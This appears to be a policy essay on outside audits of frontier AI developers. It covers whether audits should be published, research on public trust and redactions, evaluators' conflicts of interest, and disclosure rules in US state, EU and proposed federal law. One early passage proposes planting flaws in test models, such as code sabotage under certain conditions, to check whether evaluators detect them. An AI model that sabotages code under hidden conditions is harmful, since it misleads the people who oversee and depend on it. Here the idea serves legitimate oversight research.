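If publishing audits made evaluators more independent only when companies chose their own evaluators, having an independent party assign them could largely replace publication, and confidential audits would look much safer. But if publication also helped when evaluators were assigned, secrecy itself would be partly responsible for making them less independent.

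The trial would provide less evidence about judgements of catastrophic risk, because nobody can check them afterwards. A developer could help by secretly training some models to have a known flaw, such as sabotaging code under certain conditions, and asking evaluators to judge how dangerous each model was. This would test whether the evaluators understated a real danger.

METR could also run a smaller test with frontier developers if it repeats its four-company assessment, as it tentatively planned to do in late 2026. Before any company saw a draft, METR could give its conclusions to a second evaluator in a sealed file. The second evaluator could then compare them with the published report and count how many had become milder, how many had become harsher, and how many had been dropped.

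## Which audits the public has reason to trust

An honest, independent audit does the public little good if people can't tell it from a bad one. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which people often confuse. Trust is an attitude that people can hold without evidence, while trustworthiness depends on whether someone is honest, competent and reliable. People can trust too much, as investors did when they entrusted billions of dollars to the fraudster Bernie Madoff, or too little, as parents did when they distrusted the MMR vaccine and left children exposed to measles.

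By this standard, a system of AI audits would succeed if trust in a developer rose after a good audit and fell after a bad one, so that people became more confident in careful developers than in careless ones.

O'Neill thinks accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. Medical consent forms often fail to give patients usable evidence, because patients sign pages they can't understand. Simplifying the evidence can also mislead people. For example, school league tables that count exam passes treat every subject as equally hard. The AI Assurance Levels could cause similar confusion, since a headline about a company reaching "Level 2" would sound like a safety grade, when the level only describes how much the auditor checked.

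Publishing an audit is not enough to give the public reason to trust it. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) point out in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* that published material is often not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable" to people with little time or knowledge.

### What people have told pollsters

Surveys can show what people want from evaluators, but not which evaluators deserve trust. The polling company Verasight questioned 1,690 American adults in June 2026 for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 in September, according to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops.

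| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Should AI companies have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight | Should independent evaluators have to review those systems before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
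| Quinnipiac | Do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 74% do not |
| Future of Life Institute | Who should determine the development of advanced AI? | International scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific bodies ranked above technology companies |

If 89% support publication and 89% support outside review, at least 78% must support both. This suggests that wholly confidential audits would not satisfy most of the public. But the question about publication didn't mention any downside, such as helping attackers, and "results" could mean anything from a one-page summary to thousands of transcripts.

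The trust question had only two named choices, so it doesn't show how people would rate a university or a nonprofit such as METR. The nearest evidence is that scientific bodies ranked high in the Future of Life Institute's survey and that Gallup found most Americans favour testing by independent experts. People agree less about who should be in charge. In a survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, 18% of respondents wanted a coalition of AI industry leaders to monitor safety, as did 29% of those who used AI daily.

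Some of these attitudes probably have little to do with the quality of anyone's testing. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. A change of president is a more likely cause than a change in how officials test models. In Verasight's poll, 38% of Republicans trusted the government more than Anthropic and 9% trusted Anthropic more, but Republicans and Democrats supported publication almost equally.

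None of these questions asked people to choose between secret and published audits. A pollster could describe two evaluators, one who saw a company's private files but published only a verdict, and another who saw less but published all the evidence. The pollster could then ask whose finding people would rely on, and whether their answer would change if publishing the evidence might help criminals.

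### Whether openness raises trust

Experiments give little support to the idea that people automatically trust an open institution more. In 2013 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues reported that, in similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, transparency had a weak effect on trust in government and sometimes reduced it, especially in South Korea.

In a 2014 study, Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues gave people invented stories about decisions in schools. Readers were more willing to accept a decision made behind closed doors if the decision makers carefully explained it afterwards. Opening the meeting to the public raised acceptance more than such an explanation did only when those meeting came close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

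One plausible explanation is that raw records show people arguing, changing their minds and making mistakes, and an outsider can't easily tell which of these matter. Readers can learn from the reasons what the records are supposed to prove. Most people would learn more from METR's explanation of the Hugging Face attack than from the transcripts behind it. But a fluent explanation can make a bad decision seem acceptable, so reasons need to come with enough facts for somebody to check them.

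Audit reports often have passages missing, and an experiment about TWA Flight 800 suggests how readers might react. The plane exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed fuel vapour in a tank, but a conspiracy theory blamed an American missile. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned about 2,500 people to read real government documents about the crash, the same documents with black boxes added, or old recipes. The boxes covered blank space, so both groups who read about the crash had the same information.

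| What people read | Average belief in a conspiracy (1 to 6) | Share leaning towards a conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 18% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |

The documents reduced belief in the conspiracy, but redacting parts of them with black boxes undid most of the effect. People spent about as long on the redacted version as on the clean one, so they probably weren't just skimming it. In a second experiment, the researchers added a note that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. Readers of the redacted version were still more suspicious than readers of the clean one, though this time both versions reduced belief in the conspiracy.

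The participants came from an online work site and didn't represent the whole country, and the topic was a plane crash. If the result carries over to AI, evaluators who want more trust have an incentive to delete sensitive passages without marking the deletions. METR instead listed the important evidence missing from its assessment of Anthropic, which may have made some readers trust it less. METR's choice is better by O'Neill's standard, because missing evidence is a good reason for caution. The experiment can't show, however, whether readers become as cautious as they should.

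### The dispute over evaluators' affiliations

In September 2026, as developers promised to give evaluators access, critics began asking who the evaluators were. Much of the argument concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of research on extreme risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

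METR replied that it doesn't take funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models.

Other critics focused on METR's closeness to Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's statement that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported that industry sceptics thought rival developers would never accept METR as an inspector.

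In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman found that billionaires who had invested in AI companies funded charities that in turn funded evaluators, and that staff moved between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel if oil companies were inspected under a similar arrangement.

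These criticisms suggest opposite biases. An evaluator who shares effective altruists' fears might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at the company might play it down. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that risks were low but has also published serious criticism of Anthropic's evidence, so its record doesn't neatly fit either account. Accusations of opposite biases don't prove that an evaluator is neutral, but readers can't tell from the accusations alone which way to adjust a finding.

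The evaluators' replies are incomplete too. The field's small size explains why conflicts of interest are common, but they can still do harm. Refusing fees doesn't remove conflicts created by a marriage or a job offer. AI Evaluator Forum's letter says companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls on evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest.

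The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has some clear gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) noted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November. METR disclosed this but could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

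AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

Two American heart associations let experts with a relevant financial tie join the discussion of a medical guideline, but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule, so that someone negotiating for a job at a developer could explain how its systems work but would leave the conclusions to colleagues.

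Affiliations matter most when an evaluator publishes only a judgement, such as "the risk is low", because readers then have to trust whoever made it.

### How people rely on evidence they don't read

Hardly anyone will read a long audit report, and more than half of the people in Verasight's poll didn't feel they knew enough to say whom they trusted. People who don't read the published evidence can still benefit if somebody else does. Bak-Coleman found the disclosure about the job talks in METR's own notes. For his readers, Mowshowitz checked OpenAI's agreements against Altman's pledge. O'Neill compares this indirect judgement to that of a computer buyer who can't inspect the circuits and relies on the specifications, the brand and the guarantee.

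When people rely on others to check published audits, a lack of criticism is reassuring only if someone would have spoken up about a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of published audits contain a serious mistake. If critics find and publicise 90% of those mistakes, and never raise a false alarm, an audit that nobody has criticised has about a 2% chance of containing one. If they find only 10%, the chance is still about 18%, so the lack of criticism is very weak evidence that the audit is sound.

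Published evidence helps most when capable people have a reason to look for errors and can show others what they found. A rival developer has the skill and the motive, although it also wants to make its competitor look bad. Readers don't need to trust the rival's motives if it points to a calculation that a university researcher can repeat. Journalists can then explain the dispute to people who wouldn't read the report.

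This fails when the necessary facts are private, as they were when news outlets repeated Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. It can also fail when the experts all depend on the same funders or companies, because they may all miss the same problem.

Even good checking may not produce well-placed trust because, as O'Neill observes, journalists report untrustworthy behaviour and treat trustworthy behaviour as too ordinary to mention. A story about an evaluator's mistake will reach more people than one about three experts who found nothing wrong. Evaluators could help by keeping a public list of who has checked each report, what they checked, and whether they agreed.

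### Measuring whether trust is deserved

To find out whether people trust redacted audits as much as they should, researchers would need reports whose accuracy they already knew. The official account in the Flight 800 experiments was sound, so more trust was always better. A study of audits would also need inaccurate reports.

The researchers could ask evaluators to examine models with known flaws that someone had planted, and collect 20 reports with correct conclusions and 20 with wrong ones. They would then make several versions of each:

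- the conclusion alone
- a redacted report with no sign of what was missing
- the same redacted report with each gap marked and an explanation of how it affects the conclusion
- the full report

Participants would read a randomly chosen version and estimate the chance that the conclusion was right. Some would also see comments from an outside expert who had read the same version. The redactions would hide real text, unlike the black boxes in the Flight 800 documents.

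The researchers should measure success by how well readers tell correct reports from wrong ones, not by average trust. Suppose readers who saw unmarked redactions gave correct reports an average 80% chance of being right and wrong reports 75%, while readers who saw marked redactions gave them 65% and 30%. The unmarked version earned more trust, but its readers could barely tell correct reports from wrong ones, so the marked version would be much more useful. The researchers should also check whether conclusions that readers gave a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time.

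If marking the gaps lowered trust in good and bad reports equally, it would only make readers more suspicious, and evaluators would need a better way to explain what was missing. If readers could tell good reports from bad only with the expert's comments, evaluators should focus less on making reports readable for everyone and more on giving independent experts enough evidence to check them.

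## What laws and governments require to be disclosed

Experts can check an audit only if they see enough of the evidence, and so far private contracts have mostly determined how much they see. A law could set a minimum level of access that a developer can't negotiate away. California and New York both considered requiring outside audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement before passing the bills.

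The table compares those two state laws with the European Union's rules, a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act, and the voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Wherever the rules allow redactions, the developer makes them.

| Rules | Is an outside audit required? | Who receives the full version? | What must the developer publish? | Grounds for redaction | Who can challenge a redaction? |
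|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | No special procedure; the state attorney general can sue over violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
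| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not under the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | No public procedure |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | Yes, for large developers | A Commerce Department official | A summary and the redacted report | Much as in California, plus methods of preventing risks | No special procedure |
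| FRONTIER Act: assessment | Yes, for the largest developers | The same official, and the US attorney general on request | A summary and the redacted report | As for the yearly audit, plus personal privacy | The same official, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| White House Accord | Yes, but voluntary | A committee of the company's board | Nothing | Left to the company | Nobody |

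### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also explain how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any.

A developer that redacts one of these documents must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information. Readers might learn, for example, that a missing passage describes a security system. But nobody outside the company routinely checks the description against the missing text. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

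An earlier draft of California's law would have required yearly audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general within 30 days. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement on September 2, 2025, according to *AI Audits*, a legal memo from that year. One version of New York's RAISE Act also included a yearly audit and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, but the next version dropped the audit. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

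The memo attributes the trend to a wish to pass the bills more easily. According to the memo, laws without audits are simpler to implement and put fewer trade secrets at risk, but errors may stay hidden until somebody gets hurt.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires outside audits for some high-risk uses of AI, but it has no general audit requirement for developers of general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so they are supposed to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. As *AI Audits* explains, the report should include any available findings from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why there are none.

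The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can restrict the model's sale, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

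European officials can check a company's report against the model, while California's law doesn't provide for such checks. But the officials have to protect trade secrets, and the EU AI Act doesn't require them to publish their test results. Outsiders may see a fine or a restriction without the evidence behind it, and if the Commission takes no action, they may not know whether it checked the model.

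### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed disclosure rules are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republicans and Democrats introduced together in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two committees on July 23 as the latest step. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would create two kinds of outside examination:

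- **A yearly audit** would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. It would cover companies that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI.
- **A continuing assessment** would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, with a report at least every six months. It would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The assessor would need a government licence.

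The assessor would send its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer couldn't press for changes before the government saw it. The yearly audit report, however, would go to the developer first. The bill is unclear about which version the Under Secretary would then receive. One clause provides only the redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy whenever it removes something.

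The developer would have 30 days to publish either report in redacted form, along with a summary. The developer would be responsible for the summary, which could therefore sound reassuring even if the report was harsh, but readers could compare the two.

Auditors would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. In return, the developer could allow them to read sensitive files only on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputed.

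The bill would also ban developers from knowingly giving a "false impression" in the safety reports they publish with new models. Such a ban might apply to statements like Anthropic's that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but hid the company's doubts. A developer could defend itself by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

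The assessments would depend heavily on judgement. A developer would pass if its safeguards ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let evaluators work without a licence and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order that took effect as soon as the developer received it.

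Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The difference in licensing affects disclosure as well as safety. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor would have to report where its money came from and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Without licences, the public would need another way to get this information.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. If these included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers might no longer have to publish what those laws require. Anthropic replied that this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

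### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the September accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) lists four steps in the one-page accord. Each company should set up internal controls on its models, have a team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to check them too, and have an independent committee of its board receive the auditors' reports. None of these steps involves publishing the results, so a company could keep its promise with a fully confidential audit.

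On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

These deadlines are in an awkward order, because the auditors may start a month before the companies have settled the standards. Each company would also set its own standards, so two companies could pass very different audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, said the accord has a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

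The accord could still lead to more disclosure later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Companies can also publish more than the accord calls for, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to let their evaluators do so.

### The framework that the White House won't release

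The government's own testing framework is even less open. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the voluntary rules by August 1, the deadline in Trump's June order, and briefed the leading companies a few days later. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the rules or disclose which models they covered.

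Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the White House AI framework. They included groups that often disagree, such as Americans for Prosperity on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but asked to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They argued that without these, Congress can't learn from the framework when it writes laws, and smaller developers are at a disadvantage.

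Secrecy could stop a developer from designing a model to fall just below a threshold, but the administration briefed the largest developers, which have the most reason to do this. It mainly left out smaller developers, members of Congress and the public. As Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out, American regulators who approve drugs or check car safety publish at least some of their criteria or records.

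### Letting a regulator read the full report

A developer may be tempted to redact something because it is embarrassing and call it a trade secret. One remedy is to give the full report to an official who can tell the difference. The FRONTIER Act would do this for its six-monthly assessments:

1. The developer publishes the redacted report and justifies what it removed.
2. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review of any redaction that seems too broad.
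3. The Under Secretary decides within 30 days and can read the full report in private.
4. If a redaction breaks the rules, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask a court to enforce them, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Journalists, scientists and the assessor couldn't ask for a review, but the assessor could report a violation to the attorneys general. This is useful because the assessor knows better than anyone what is missing. The yearly audit has no such review, even though its auditor would also see the unredacted documents.

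Reviews would be fairly quick, because the Under Secretary would have to decide each challenge within 30 days. If METR's November 5 assessment of Anthropic had come under these rules, the Under Secretary would have had until December 5 to decide a challenge made that day. But the bill doesn't say that the Under Secretary can order a company to restore the text. If the company refused to restore it, a court case could easily last until after the next six-monthly report.

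Reviewing the redactions should be manageable. If five developers each published two reports a year with 50 redactions in each report, and officials spent three hours on each redaction, the work would take 1,500 hours, a little less than one person's working year. It would be harder to find reviewers who could judge whether a detail about training would help a rival and who didn't hope to work for the developer or the rival next.

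Companies also worry that anything they give the government could become public. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the six-monthly assessments completely. It has no such exemption for the yearly audits, so the Under Secretary would have to rely on the existing exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information. A complete exemption would encourage companies to be open with the regulator, but it would also prevent a journalist from asking a court whether the regulator had been too generous. Like METR, the office would be a target for hackers.

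The regulator might also face political pressure. The Under Secretary would work in the same department as the federal testing centre. The centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). State attorneys general could help because they don't answer to the president, but the bill doesn't make clear whether they would get the full assessments or only the redacted ones. If they got only the redacted ones, they would have to guess which passages to challenge.

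Bills introduced in Illinois and Michigan in 2025 would each have required a yearly audit that included a check for possible violations of the redaction rules. The auditor would already have seen the redacted information, so the check wouldn't add to the risk of a leak. But the company would choose the auditor, so the check would work best alongside a regulator.

### Publishing after a fixed delay

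The other remedy is to require developers to publish redacted text after a set period. None of the rules in the table does this. California's law requires developers to keep the redacted text for five years, but they never have to publish it and may delete it after that.

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay its public safety report in one case, when it first supplies a model to customers in confidence for security reasons. The developer could then hold back the report until the model's first ordinary release, but would have to send it to the Under Secretary in the meantime.

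A broader rule could make every redaction expire after a set period, such as 18 months, unless a regulator approved an extension. The evidence missing from METR's November 2026 report would then come out in May 2028. The company would have to explain why the information still needed to be secret, so nobody would first have to suspect a bad redaction. A manager deciding whether to hide an embarrassing result would know that the public would eventually see it. American audit regulators already use the threat of later publication to get accounting firms to fix their problems.

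The clearest objection is that the evidence might come out too late, since a warning about a model nobody uses any more protects few people. Instructions for making a virus more infectious will still be dangerous in 18 months, and a company may still be using a training method it redacted two years earlier. Staff who expect everything to come out may also tell auditors less or write less down.

Companies could also challenge the rule in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising not to. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A delay rule would therefore be safer if it applied only to future audits. Even then, a court might strike it down, as a federal appeals court did in 2002 with a Massachusetts law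 that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients.

The two remedies suit different kinds of redaction:

| What the developer removed | A regulator reads the full report | The redaction expires |
|---|---|---|
| An embarrassing result that contains no real secret | The public could see it within months | The public sees it late, but the company has less reason to hide it |
| A forecast about an unreleased model | The regulator would probably let the company keep it secret | Works well, because readers can compare the forecast with what happened |
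| A training method still in use | The regulator can confirm that the secret is real | Could help rivals unless the company gets an extension |
| Instructions for a biological or cyber attack | The regulator can confirm that the danger is real | Should not apply |

A law could combine them by having the regulator review disputed redactions immediately and decide later which ones to extend. It should also require the regulator to publish how many extensions each company requested and received. If the regulator approved 98 out of 100 requests, Congress and the public would have reason to ask whether it was checking them properly.
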